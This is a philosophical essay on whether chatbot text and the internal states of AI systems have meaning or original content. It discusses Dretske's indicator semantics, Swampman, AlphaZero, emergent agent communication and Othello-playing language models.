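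A program could produce that request only by absurd luck, and many people may have no firm view about the case. A more ordinary example, such as a company's program that sends prompts to a model overnight, would still involve human intentions. Somebody set up the program, and her general intentions might cover every prompt it sends, as the bank's cover its letters.

### The reader

Most chatbot text has a reader, who usually understands it easily. The simplest proposal is that the text means whatever readers take it to mean. But then a sentence about Shakespeare that the wind happened to form in the sand would be just as meaningful as one an admirer of Shakespeare had written there.

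Cappelen and Dever (2024) offer a more careful proposal in *Making AI Intelligible*. They adapt the philosopher Timothy Williamson's idea that we should interpret people in the way that credits them with the most knowledge. For AI systems, Cappelen and Dever instead prefer the theory of content that maximises the interpreter's knowledge. If we read a chatbot's sentence about Madrid as ordinary English, we can learn what the capital of Spain is. If the wind happened to write Shakespeare's date of birth, we couldn't learn the date from it, because the wind could just as easily have written the wrong year.

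Lederman and Mahowald think an appeal to readers is the most promising option for a bibliotechnist, but they object to Cappelen and Dever's version of it. They imagine a frog that has evolved to croak only on nights before rain, and whose croak sounds like "rain" to an English speaker. A listener can use the croak to learn about tomorrow's weather, so the proposal seems to imply that the croak is a meaningful word. Intuitively, it is only a sign of rain, as dark clouds are.

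Cappelen and Dever could also require the producer to have learned from people who use the language. This would exclude the frog and include the model. But the people who wrote the training text would then supply much of the meaning again, and they never wrote about Marion Starlight.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that we should interpret a chatbot in whatever way is most useful to us, but they don't see why that would make the interpretation correct. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) makes the related point that a reader can interpret a model's output as she would a sentence in a book. The difficulty is in how the output is produced, because the model generates new text without human perception, memory or intention. In the guessing game, a player who takes Marion Starlight to be Saint-Just may learn several true things about him, so what readers can learn won't necessarily show that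 her guess is wrong.

Cappelen and Dever also have a theory of how a model's names can refer that doesn't rely on anyone's intention. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye report it, the theory resembles Evans's in that a model can refer to the main causal source of information it received in training. The facts that GPT-4 gave about Marion Starlight presumably came mostly from texts about Robespierre. If so, one could extend the theory so that the name refers to him even if all those facts are also true of Saint-Just. Researchers could investigate this by checking whether internal features for Robespierre or for Saint-Just helped to produce the passage.

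This seems a better answer than any of the appeals to human intentions, but it is incomplete. The information about Bram comes from the picture, which wasn't in the training data, so the theory would need to be extended further. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also point out that not every effect represents its cause. A scar left by a knife isn't about the knife. Cappelen and Dever therefore have to explain why the causal link between Robespierre and "Marion Starlight" amounts to reference.

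### An accidental duplicate

The cases we have considered so far each remove one human source and leave others:

| Case | What it removes | Who could still supply meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Unrated model | Raters | Authors, designers, prompter, readers |
| Team A's model | Designers who wanted it to converse | Authors, prompter, readers |
| Random prompt | Prompter | Authors, designers, raters, readers |

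They suggest that the text can have meaning without raters, without designers who wanted a chatbot, or without a prompter. But different people might supply the meaning in different cases. To test this, we have to remove several of these people at once.

In a 1987 paper, Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and happens to assemble an exact physical duplicate of him. As Wheeler retells the story, this Swampman greets Davidson's friends and writes essays as Davidson would. Swampman says "tree" at the right moments, but he didn't learn the word from anyone. Davidson held that Swampman's words would not be about trees or people, because no causal history connects the words with them.

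Wheeler applies this to an accidental duplicate of a language model, which nobody designed or trained on human text. It would give the same answers as the original, but he thinks none of them would be true. He therefore agrees with Koch that the meaning of a real model's text depends partly on people having written the training text deliberately, though they disagree about how the training text contributes.

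Not everyone will share Wheeler's judgement. The wind's sentence in the sand is a single coincidence, but the duplicate, once formed by coincidence, would answer thousands of questions as well as the original does. Someone who found it could check its answers and learn to rely on it, so its text would presumably be meaningful under Cappelen and Dever's proposal. On inheritance accounts, the text means nothing, because the duplicate didn't get its words from anyone.

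Searle thinks that what is in a person's head settles what his thoughts are about, so he should say that Swampman thinks about trees just as Davidson did. If Davidson is right instead, people also need the right history for their thoughts to be about trees. But their history includes their own encounters with trees, whereas a model trained only on text depends entirely on what others saw and wrote.

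A picture drawn by the accidental duplicate is harder to explain for anyone who thinks that its meaning must come from humans. Suppose the duplicate draws two towers, labels the taller one "Bram", and reliably uses that label when a change to the picture affects that tower. The tower, the label and the connection between them are all new. The duplicate's other words may mean nothing, but it is less clear that a human past could add anything to this connection. Similarly, someone who accepts Davidson's verdict on Swampman could still say that he would soon be able to refer to people he met after leaving the swamp.

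### When people disagree or nobody reads

If several people can give a chatbot's text its meaning, they may intend different things by the same sentence. Suppose a gym's website has a chatbot whose hidden instructions use "member" only for people with annual contracts. Someone who pays monthly asks whether members can use the pool for free, and the chatbot answers that they can. The developer wanted the model to use ordinary English, the gym meant only annual customers, and the user thinks the answer covers her. If each of these intentions could settle what "member" meant, the answer would be both true and false.

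Human speech raises the same problem. Stone and Stojnić imagine a doctor who thinks it is four o'clock because his watch has stopped, when it is actually five. He wants Mary to have her medication at six, so he points to the room he thinks is hers and tells the nurse that "she" should have it in two hours. But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane. The nurse gives Jane the medication at seven and can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions. The public meaning of the doctor's words differed from what he had in mind.

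Philosophers who think meaning depends on intentions also limit what a speaker can privately intend. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that Sita can't use "boot" for part of a car when talking to Canadians, because she has no reason to expect them to understand. For the same reason, the gym's hidden instructions shouldn't change what "member" means to a customer who can't see them. If the chatbot's answer has a meaning, it is the one she can get from English conventions and the conversation, and none of the three parties can choose a different one.

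But English has no convention for "Marion Starlight", so this solution won't cover invented names. The difficulty is greater when AI agents write to each other and no human reads the messages. Suppose one agent finds that a shop's website loses orders from customers whose names contain an apostrophe. It calls this "the Larch fault" in a message to another agent, which finds the fault and repairs it. The developers and the shop's owner have never heard the label.

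Cappelen and Dever raise the possibility of AI systems interpreting one another. To apply their proposal to these two agents, we would have to ask whether the second agent can know anything. If it can't, the message's only reader gains no knowledge from it. If it can, we have already credited a machine with a mental state, and that makes it harder to deny that the first agent could intend something by the label. We could instead appeal to what a human would learn from reading the message, but then its meaning would depend on a reader who may never exist.

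### The model's own attitudes

The remaining option is that the model itself intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald think this would be a simple solution, since people introduce new names in this way. They take the problem as some evidence, though not proof, that models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

They rely on interpretationism, the view that a system has these attitudes if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Dennett's approach is one example. On their account, a good explanation yields predictions that are easy to work out and fairly accurate in many different circumstances. If we say that a friend wants coffee, we can predict that she'll buy some, won't want more after several cups, and may want it again tomorrow.

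Suppose we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history. It may then say that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. We could in principle explain these answers by the model's weights, but they are much easier to predict if we say that the model believes Lu is a history professor. This can work even when the model is wrong. If it invents the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. If its answers about everything were wildly inconsistent, interpretationists would deny that it had beliefs.

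We could test the explanation of Marion Starlight in a similar way. Suppose researchers stopped GPT-4 halfway through its description, made many copies of the conversation and asked each copy who Marion Starlight was. If they all answered "Robespierre", it would be useful to say that the model had already chosen him. If some answered "Saint-Just", the model probably hadn't chosen either man when it started to write, and there may have been no right answer to guess.

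Anyone who accepts that the model chose Robespierre must give up bibliotechnism and adopt interpretationism or another theory of mind on which models have attitudes. Searle would call the intention merely as-if, however well it predicted the model's behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a system needs little to have the kind of attitudes they mean. On many views, spiders and fish have beliefs and desires, and interpretationism doesn't require a system to be conscious or intelligent to have them.

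Those who reject these attitudes must either explain how something without intentions can introduce a name or deny that the name refers. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for the denial, because a bibliotechnist could still hold that most of a model's text has meaning. Little is lost by denying that "Marion Starlight" refers, since a reader could still learn facts about Robespierre from the passage. The denial is harder to accept for the Larch fault, because the second agent used the label to find the right fault.

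Even if GPT-4 did intend to refer to Robespierre, that intention may not have original content. The model had never encountered Robespierre, and whatever represented him inside it came from people's writing about him. The intention could be the model's own while its connection to Robespierre depended on those people. Bram and the Larch fault are better candidates for original content, because the model could keep track of them without relying on what anyone had written about them.

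## Dretske: learning as a source of original content

A model that keeps track of the Larch fault seems to have a state that is about the fault, although nobody decided what that state would mean. Fred Dretske tried to explain how animals come to have such states. In "Misrepresentation" (1986) and *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he argues that a state in an animal's brain can acquire content of its own when the animal learns from experience. He explains this content in terms of something simpler, the relation between a physical sign and what it indicates.

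### From signs to mistakes

Smoke indicates fire because there is normally no smoke without fire. Feser (2010), summarizing Dretske's "Misrepresentation", gives the example of metal, which expands as it warms. Its expansion is therefore a natural sign of a rise in temperature, whether or not anyone notices or interprets it. Dretske calls this relation natural meaning or indication.

For Dretske, a signal can't indicate something that isn't true. A ringing doorbell normally indicates that somebody is pressing the button, but if a short circuit makes it ring, it doesn't indicate that anybody is pressing the button. Indication therefore differs from content, which can be wrong.

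The faulty doorbell is *supposed* to indicate somebody at the button, but only because people installed it for that purpose. Dretske calls such a purpose an assigned function, and he regards any meaning that depends on one as "tainted" by the purposes and beliefs of the people who assigned it. The states of Dennett's two-bitser have this sort of meaning.

Many older thermostats contain a strip of two metals that bends as the room cools. The strip indicates the temperature whether or not anyone uses it. An engineer can connect it to a boiler so that the heating comes on when the strip bends far enough. The strip then has the function of indicating the room's temperature, and if somebody puts a lamp under the thermostat, it will misrepresent the room as warm. But it has this function only because the engineer had beliefs about metal and wanted a warm room.

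Dretske therefore looks for natural functions, which a state has regardless of anyone's purposes for it. He proposes that learning can give a brain state control over behaviour, as the engineer gave the strip control over the boiler, but without anyone having beliefs about that state.

### A toad learns about bees

Suppose a young toad lives beside a pond with plenty of bumblebees. Whenever something small with yellow and black bands comes close, its visual system goes into what we can call the stripe state. No other insects near this pond have such bands. Dretske's account would then go like this:

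1. The stripe state indicates a bee, just as expanding metal indicates warmth. It has no special effect on what the toad does, and the toad snaps at bees as it snaps at other insects.
2. The toad catches a bee, which stings its tongue. After a few such meals, the stripe state makes the toad duck and keep its mouth shut.
3. The stripe state now controls part of the toad's behaviour because it indicated bees. If it had occurred at random, the toad would not have learned to duck.
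4. The state has thereby acquired the natural function of indicating bees.
5. A harmless hoverfly with the same bands arrives from a nearby garden. The toad goes into the stripe state and ducks. The state has failed to do its job, so it has misrepresented the hoverfly as a bee.

According to the philosopher Stephen Stich, Dretske counts a state that has acquired such a function and helps shape behaviour as a belief, or at least a "proto-belief". Its content is original in the strict sense because nobody's intentional states conferred it; the bees, for example, did not intend to teach the toad anything.

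The third step matters most to Dretske, who distinguishes what triggers a behaviour from why the trigger has that effect. A physiologist could explain what makes the toad duck now by describing nerve activity, without mentioning bees. But to explain why this activity leads the toad to duck rather than snap, we have to say what the activity indicated while the toad was learning. Dretske thinks this is how content can make a difference to what an animal does. He denied that the computers of the 1980s had content of this sort. A calculator works the same way whether we take its symbols to stand for pounds or for sheep, so what they mean to us doesn't explain what it does.

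Lynne Rudder Baker charged Dretske's theory with circularity, since it seems to explain a state's control over behaviour by its meaning, and its meaning by its control over behaviour. *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics* (Richardson 1996) defends Dretske against her. The apparent circle disappears if we distinguish indication, which can't be wrong, from content, which can. Indication explains how the stripe state came to control the toad's behaviour, and the state has content once it has acquired that control because of what it indicates.

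### When learning ends

In the example, the hoverfly arrives after the toad has learned to duck. If hoverflies had been there from the start, the stripe state would have indicated only that a bee or a hoverfly was near, and ducking from a hoverfly might not have been a mistake. So Dretske seems to need a point at which learning ends and error becomes possible. Fodor questions whether such a point exists. Any choice of one looks arbitrary, because animals never entirely stop learning.

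Fodor also argues that keeping hoverflies away until the toad has finished learning doesn't help. If one had come near during learning, it would have produced the stripe state too. The state was therefore always a response to banded insects in general, and it was only luck that the ones the toad met were all bees. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, agrees that Dretske's appeal to learning fails to show how misrepresentation is possible.

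Dretske could reply that the toad learned to duck because the stripe state went along with insects that stung it, and hoverflies don't sting. If it had eaten a hoverfly during those weeks, the good meal would have weakened its tendency to duck. Hoverflies therefore play no part in explaining why it ducks, whenever they arrive. On this reply, we only need to know which encounters taught the toad to duck, and those were all with bees, so we don't need a whistle.

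However, the reply loosens the connection with indication. If there are a few hoverflies around the pond, the stripe state no longer strictly indicates bees, but the toad will still learn to duck. Ducking might be worthwhile even if most banded insects were harmless, since a sting may harm the toad more than a missed meal. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar point about prey animals, which may often react to a predator that isn't there because failing to react to a real one would be much worse. *Indication and adaptation* (1992) concludes that Dretske's attempt to combine reliable correlation with function fails, but that we can learn from the failure how to build a better theory. A natural repair is to keep the function and require only that the state carried enough information to be useful.

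The stings also leave some uncertainty about what the state means. Every bee the toad met was also a stinging insect, so we can't say whether the toad makes a mistake when it ducks from a wasp. Dretske wanted more definite contents than this, and in "Misrepresentation" he considers animals that can learn new ways of detecting the same thing. Suppose the toad also learns to recognise bees by their buzz, so that the sound produces the same state as the bands, and perhaps learns other cues later. The sights and sounds that produce the state change during the toad's life, but they are all signs of bees. This is a good reason to say that the state is about bees and not about yellow and black bands, though it doesn't help us choose between "bee" and "stinging insect".

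### States that an animal inherits

Another species of toad might duck from banded insects as soon as it is old enough to hunt, because ancestors that ate bees left fewer offspring. Dennett argues that if learning can give a state a function during one animal's life, natural selection can give the same function to an innate state over the history of a species. The toad's inherited state that responds to stripes would then have content too.

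Dretske accepted that his theory gave no content to innate states, and said he didn't think there were any innate concepts or beliefs. He told Dennett that we use beliefs and desires to explain behaviour that an animal acquires during its own life. The difference between the two toads is real, since the first ducks because of what its own stripe states indicated, while the second would duck even if bees had died out before it hatched.

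This difference may be a reason to credit only the first toad with a belief, but it doesn't show that the second toad's state can't be wrong. If both toads duck from a hoverfly, they seem to make the same mistake. If Dennett is right about inherited states, original content is more common than Dretske thought, since nobody's beliefs or purposes gave those states their functions.

Dretske's emphasis on individual learning also shapes his view of machines. When Dennett described the robot that protects a sleeper, Dretske replied that some of its states would probably acquire natural functions during its first days or years of service. He thought people could in principle create an artifact that acquired original intentionality, but not one that had it at the moment of creation. The functions that engineers built into the robot would be merely assigned, however well the engineers foresaw its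 surroundings.

Suppose one robot spends ten years learning to recognise signs of a flood, and its owner then copies all its settings into a new robot. The new robot avoids floods just as well, but it hasn't learned anything yet. Dretske would apparently have to say that its flood warnings on the first day have no original content. But the new robot has those settings only because they worked in the old one. If toads can inherit functions from their ancestors, it seems reasonable that robots can inherit them by copying.

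### Training that concerns the world

Language models learn too, at least in the sense that training changes them in response to their errors. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some of this training gives a model's internal states functions that concern the world outside language. In the version of their paper published in 2026, they set two conditions for a state to be about something independently of human interpreters. The state must carry information about that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

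Coelho Mollo and Millière think the first condition is fairly easy to meet, because the people who wrote the training text live in the world. Like most people, a model depends on others for its connection with enriched uranium, but this concerns how its states come to be about uranium, not whether they are. They grant that a text-only model depends on other people for all its connections with the world, which makes it substantially different from animals.

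The second condition is harder. In pre-training, a model succeeds when it predicts the next token. Many people have written that goldfish forget everything after three seconds, which is false. A state that helps the model predict "three seconds" after "A goldfish's memory lasts" still performs its function, so that function seems to concern what people write, not what goldfish can remember.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training with human feedback can change this. People rank the model's answers to factual questions by standards such as truthfulness. A second network learns to predict these rankings and supplies the scores for reinforcement learning. If the raters know about goldfish, the claim that goldfish have a three-second memory will now score badly. States that carry information about goldfish will persist because they help produce true answers. When such a state later contributes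 to a false answer, it has failed at its function and so has misrepresented something.

More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest two other sources of such functions:

- A prompt can set a standard that depends on the world. In a 2022 experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, GPT-3 saw a few colour words paired with numerical codes for the colours, and then had to supply codes for other colour words. Any function that a model acquires in this way is temporary, because its weights don't change.
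- Prediction alone may be enough in a narrow domain. A network trained only on records of moves in a board game may develop states that track the positions of the pieces, because this is the best way to predict legal moves.

On this account, adding pictures or a body to a model doesn't automatically connect it with the world. CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, doesn't qualify, because its training rewarded only correct matches. SayCan used a language model to break down requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot, but nobody used the robot's successes and failures to train the model. The robot's movements therefore couldn't give the model's states new functions.

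*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the question of whether models could be just as successful without any such connection. The question matters because the selection condition concerns *why* a state persisted. If raters never checked facts and preferred confident prose, training could favour states that carried information about what people find convincing. To know whether a particular model met the condition, we would have to examine how it was trained and what its states do. The general argument shows only that a model trained on text could meet it.

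### Who sets the standard

A frog that keeps snapping at shadows goes hungry whatever anyone thinks, whereas a language model that gives a false answer gets a low score only because people have set up training that way. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, Cojocariu (2026) therefore argues that the connection between the model's history of selection and the world is borrowed from human raters. Wojciech Kryszak makes a related objection in a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 summary for the Brains Blog. He compares the model to an automatic controller, such as an oven thermostat, because people tune both devices and judge whether they succeed. On this view, the functions that result from training would seem to be assigned, like the thermostat's.

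Dretske gives this view some support when he remarks that a device with an assigned function might have meant something else if our purposes had been different. The same is true of a language model, since its states would have acquired different functions if engineers had chosen different data or a different score. But it is also true of a dog whose trainer gives it a biscuit each time it sits down beside a suitcase containing explosives. If she had wanted truffles, the dog would have learned to find truffles. Yet few people would conclude that the dog detects explosives only in the sense in which a dial shows the temperature.

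Suppose the trainer kept all her samples in the same brand of plastic tub, and the dog learned to sit when it smells the plastic. She intended it to respond to explosives, but her intention can't make its state indicate explosives. When it sits beside somebody's plastic lunchbox, it has failed at the job she gave it, but it hasn't mistaken what it smells. By contrast, a doorbell that was wired wrongly and has never worked is still supposed to indicate that somebody is at the button, because its function depends entirely on what people meant it to do.

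So the dog can have an assigned job while the states it uses to do that job have natural functions. I think the same is true of a trained network. Developers give a chatbot the job of answering truthfully, but they don't select an internal state and give it the job of indicating facts about goldfish, the way the engineer selected the metal strip. Training strengthens whatever connections improve the score, including ones that rely on some unnoticed equivalent of the plastic tub.

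An important difference between the dog and the network is that the dog already liked biscuits, and the trainer only decided when it would get them. An untrained network doesn't want a high score, so the engineers have to decide what counts as success. Someone could accept that nobody assigned jobs to the network's states and still object that humans set the entire standard by which those states succeed or fail.

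Selective breeding is a closer comparison in this respect. Shepherds' preferences determined which sheepdogs had puppies, just as the score determines which of a network's connections become stronger, and the dogs didn't have to want anything the shepherds offered. If inherited states can have natural functions, the states that make an untrained puppy attend to sheep surely have them. So selection by a human standard doesn't by itself make a function assigned rather than natural. Dretske couldn't use this comparison, because he denied that innate states have content, but he might not need it if he regarded a network's training as learning.

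Parents also choose much of what a child learns, and often decide whether she has got it right. If a father teaches his daughter to recognise bees, her later belief that there is a bee in the kitchen is still hers. If he also wrongly teaches her that hoverflies sting, she may catch one and find out that they don't. A model that learns only from raters can't check their judgements this way. If all the raters believe the story about goldfish, training will favour the false answer, and the states that help produce it will have done what training selected them to do.

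This seems to be the correct part of Cojocariu's objection. The objection raises a doubt about what the functions of the model's states concern, though it doesn't show that the raters assigned those functions. Perhaps a state's function is to indicate what raters believe about goldfish rather than facts about goldfish. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that when raters check their facts, the truth about goldfish explains their scores. As with "bee" and "stinging insect", the history may fit both descriptions. Developers can sometimes separate the two with a score that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer, such as whether a computer program passes a test.

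A better score wouldn't satisfy Cojocariu. He thinks a child is connected with cats through seeing, hearing and touching them before she learns the word, which then becomes linked with this experience. A model trained on text has only the word, and he argues that no test in language could distinguish a real connection with cats from great skill with words. That may be true of tests that look only at a model's answers, but Dretske's account doesn't rely on them, because a state's function depends on its history. Cojocariu would have to show that a history of selection can't give a state content unless the system also has experience. The frog has both, so it doesn't settle the question.

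Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that training may lead a model's states to track features of the world for which people have no concept. If a state came to control a model's answers because it indicated such a feature, it would be hard to say the model had borrowed the state's content from the raters or the people who wrote the training text, since none of them had thought about that feature.

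## Evidence from systems that learn beyond human text

If training led a model to track something nobody had ever thought about, the content of its state would be new, but not necessarily original. A thermometer's reading has only derived intentionality, even if no one has ever thought of that temperature. Content can also be original without being new. Countless toads have learned to duck from bees, but a toad that learns to do so now doesn't learn it from them.

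Researchers have built several systems that learned things they could not simply have copied from people. People still contributed to each system. They may have supplied the symbols, decided what the symbols mean, or set the goal, whereas the maker of a thermometer does all three.

### AlphaZero

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. It had learned partly from records of human games, but DeepMind's next programs did not use them. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe one of these, AlphaZero, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi only by playing against itself.

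AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of how the game will end. A search procedure uses both to explore promising continuations and then chooses a move. At the start of training, the weights are random, and so is the play. When a game ends, the program scores it as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the weights to bring the network's estimates closer to the actual results and its move probabilities closer to the moves the search favoured.

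In chess, AlphaZero played 44 million training games in nine hours. After four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, a champion conventional program, and the finished version won 28 games of a 100-game match and drew the other 72. AlphaZero won the match even though it examined only 80,000 positions a second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish.

Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero the rules of each game, an input format that matched the grid of the board, the typical number of legal moves and a limit on the length of a game, but no human games or advice about good moves. During training, it still discovered, and often played, each of the 12 most popular human chess openings. A later study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that researchers could also predict many human chess concepts from the network's internal activity, although nothing in the training had rewarded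 humanlike play. AlphaZero had therefore learned things that chess players already knew without borrowing them from those players.

Humans chose the numbers that stand for a white bishop in AlphaZero's input, and they decided that the program should try to win. But they didn't decide what any of its internal states would stand for, and no human writing about bishops shaped those states. The states are good candidates for original content, unless all their functions count as assigned because people chose the program's goal. The sheepdog case gives us reason to doubt that.

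Chess is an unusually easy subject to learn about in this way, though. A formal game is the same whatever its pieces are made of, as Haugeland's peg solitaire showed. Only its starting position and its moves make a piece a bishop, so a program that has the rules is missing nothing about bishops. There is much more to Elba than any rules for using its name, so AlphaZero doesn't show that a system could come to represent Elba without help from people who knew about the island. What AlphaZero learns is also narrow. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the same method works for several games, but a network that has learned chess can't play Go well.

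### Chess ideas that grandmasters lacked

AlphaZero may also have learned things about chess that no human knew. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find some of these and teach them to people. They searched for them as follows:

1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Such disagreements probably involve things that the program learned late.
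2. They compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with worse ones that its search had considered. They then looked for a vector, a pattern of internal activity, that was consistently stronger along the preferred continuation, or consistently weaker if the plan was to avoid something.
3. They tested whether a "student" network could learn to play by the same idea. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that usually disagreed with the final version about the positions in question. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
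4. They checked whether AlphaZero's games accounted for the vector better than human grandmasters' games did. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

Four grandmasters, all with current or former world championship titles, then tried to solve puzzles that exemplified the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

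| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct solutions out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and did worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moves it further forward, where it tempts Black to attack it with a pawn, and then brings it back to the square the grandmaster chose. This seemingly wasteful detour leaves Black's king slightly weaker, so in one continuation White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. If Black's pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would lose.

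Four people are too few to establish much, and Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. They accept that the first puzzles may simply have prompted the players to look for strange moves. A comparison group that practised on equally strange but unrelated puzzles would have helped rule this out. It is also unclear how new the ideas are. Chess players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the way AlphaZero combined them surprised the grandmasters.

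Other chess networks may have unfamiliar concepts too. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) examined one with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. Researchers could detect human concepts with 70–85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% by layer 15. The later layers may use concepts that people lack, or they may just be converting the position into a move. The same network plays much closer to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares, so some of its skill evidently depends on familiar patterns rather than a deeper grasp of the game.

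If the grandmasters did learn from AlphaZero, humans can now get ideas from machines as well as the other way round. A grandmaster who understands the bishop's detour can use it in positions that AlphaZero never reached, and her thoughts about those positions are her own. Someone who denies that AlphaZero represents anything can still agree that she learned from it, as we learn about past droughts from tree rings.

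Something similar may have happened in Go. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly different parts of the board depended on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This "tension" was highest in 2016–2019, just after AlphaGo's victory, and has stayed above its old level, close to that of some neural programs. Players didn't simply copy where the programs placed their stones. But the rise began after 2008, when Go programs were still much weaker than professionals, so AlphaGo can't be the whole explanation. A historical trend also can't establish the title's claim that AI taught humans to handle complexity.

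### Signals that agents invent

AlphaZero receives positions in a code that people devised, but in other experiments the systems have to develop their own. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which several agents share a task and each needs information that only another agent has. The agents can exchange a small set of signals with no preassigned meanings, and reinforcement learning rewards them for succeeding at the task.

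Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, set up a guessing game of this kind with 64 objects that differed in colour, shape and style. One agent, the answerer, had an object such as a dotted green square. The other, the questioner, couldn't see the object but had to report two of its properties, such as its colour and style. The questioner sent a signal and the answerer replied, and after two such exchanges the questioner guessed. Both agents scored 1 for a correct guess and −10 for a wrong one.

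The agents trained on 80% of the objects and learned to guess these perfectly. Kottur and colleagues then tested them on the rest, under three sets of restrictions:

| Signals available | Both properties right for new objects | How the code worked |
|---|---|---|
| 64 for each agent | 25.6% | The answerer mostly ignored the question and gave each object its own pairs of signals |
| 3 for questions, 12 for answers | 38.5% | The meaning of the answerer's second signal depended on its first |
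| 3 for questions, 4 for answers, and the answerer had no memory | 74.4% | Each signal worked the same way in both rounds |

Only the last code resembles a language. The questioner used Y to ask about shape and X to ask about colour. The signal 1 meant "triangle" in reply to Y and "blue" in reply to X. The agents could therefore describe a blue triangle even if they had never encountered one. But they developed this code only because the researchers had ruled out easier ones.

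Later work broadly agrees. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020) concluded that agents may not need a code with reusable parts to handle new combinations, but that new agents learn such a code more easily. *Intrinsically Motivated Compositional Language Emergence* (2020) listed other differences from human language, including that the codes don't use short words for common things. In *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, Boldt and Mortensen (2025) adjusted the settings of a signalling game to make the resulting codes as statistically similar to human language as possible. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) extended the approach from pairs to a population of agents, which settled on shared symbols without central control. But *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring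 Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) still describes it as a consistent finding that invented codes often differ systematically from human language.

This difference doesn't show that the signals lack content, since a toad's stripe state has no grammar either. If anything, the strangeness of the codes is evidence that the agents didn't get them from us. Kottur and colleagues had to work out what the signals meant after training, and if they had misread one, the agents would have cooperated just as well. The signals could also be wrong, since the answerer sometimes gave the wrong colour when the questioner asked about an unfamiliar object.

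However, these agents never saw colours. The answerer received a string of numbers that the researchers had labelled "blue". If they had labelled it "wool", the same training would have produced the same code, and the signal 1 would presumably have meant wool. The agents developed their own pairing of signals and inputs, but people had decided what the inputs stood for. Agents that received pictures from a camera would depend less on such labels, because an object's colour would affect what they received.

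Language models that develop their own codes depend on people in a different way. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), one model describes a picture and another has to pick it out from several. Both models already know ordinary language when they are prompted to develop a special one for the task. *GlossoGen* (2026) found that language-model agents changed their language only under pressure to communicate more effectively. Such agents may invent a useful expression, like "the Larch fault", but they build it from meanings they inherited.

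### Othello without human games

A network can also learn from text that no person wrote. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A player who encloses a line of the opponent's discs flips them to her own colour. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers had a computer generate games by choosing legal moves at random, then trained a small language model on those games to predict the next legal move.

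The network's vocabulary consisted of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc (*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, 2023). Nobody gave it the rules, and the records listed only the squares that players chose, such as A4, not which discs changed colour. Because the legal moves depend on the colour of every disc on the board, a network that kept track of the board would predict better. *Emergent World Representations* concludes that the network keeps such a record internally and uses it to produce its moves.

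In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the test with seven kinds of language model. They matched the models' internal states to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without labelled examples, and found that the models had learned very similar features. So the result isn't specific to one network.

People named the squares, set the goal of predicting legal moves, and wrote the program that followed the rules. But the network's record of the board wasn't a copy of anything in its training data. This is good evidence against the view that a system trained only to predict tokens can have internal states that concern nothing except tokens. It is weaker evidence about models that learn from ordinary text. A list of Othello moves determines the whole position and contains no mistakes, whereas human writing leaves out most of the world and includes false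 claims like the one about goldfish.

### Reinforcement learning after human text

Reinforcement learning can take a language model beyond anything in its training text. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it had trained to solve mathematics and programming problems without first imitating worked examples by people. The model learned from whether its answers were correct.

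*Absolute Zero* (2025) leaves out the human-written problems too. A language model proposes a task about a computer program, such as predicting what the program will output. Software runs the program to check that the task is valid, and then the model tries to solve it. If the model predicts 7 and the program outputs 9, the prediction is wrong regardless of anyone's opinion.

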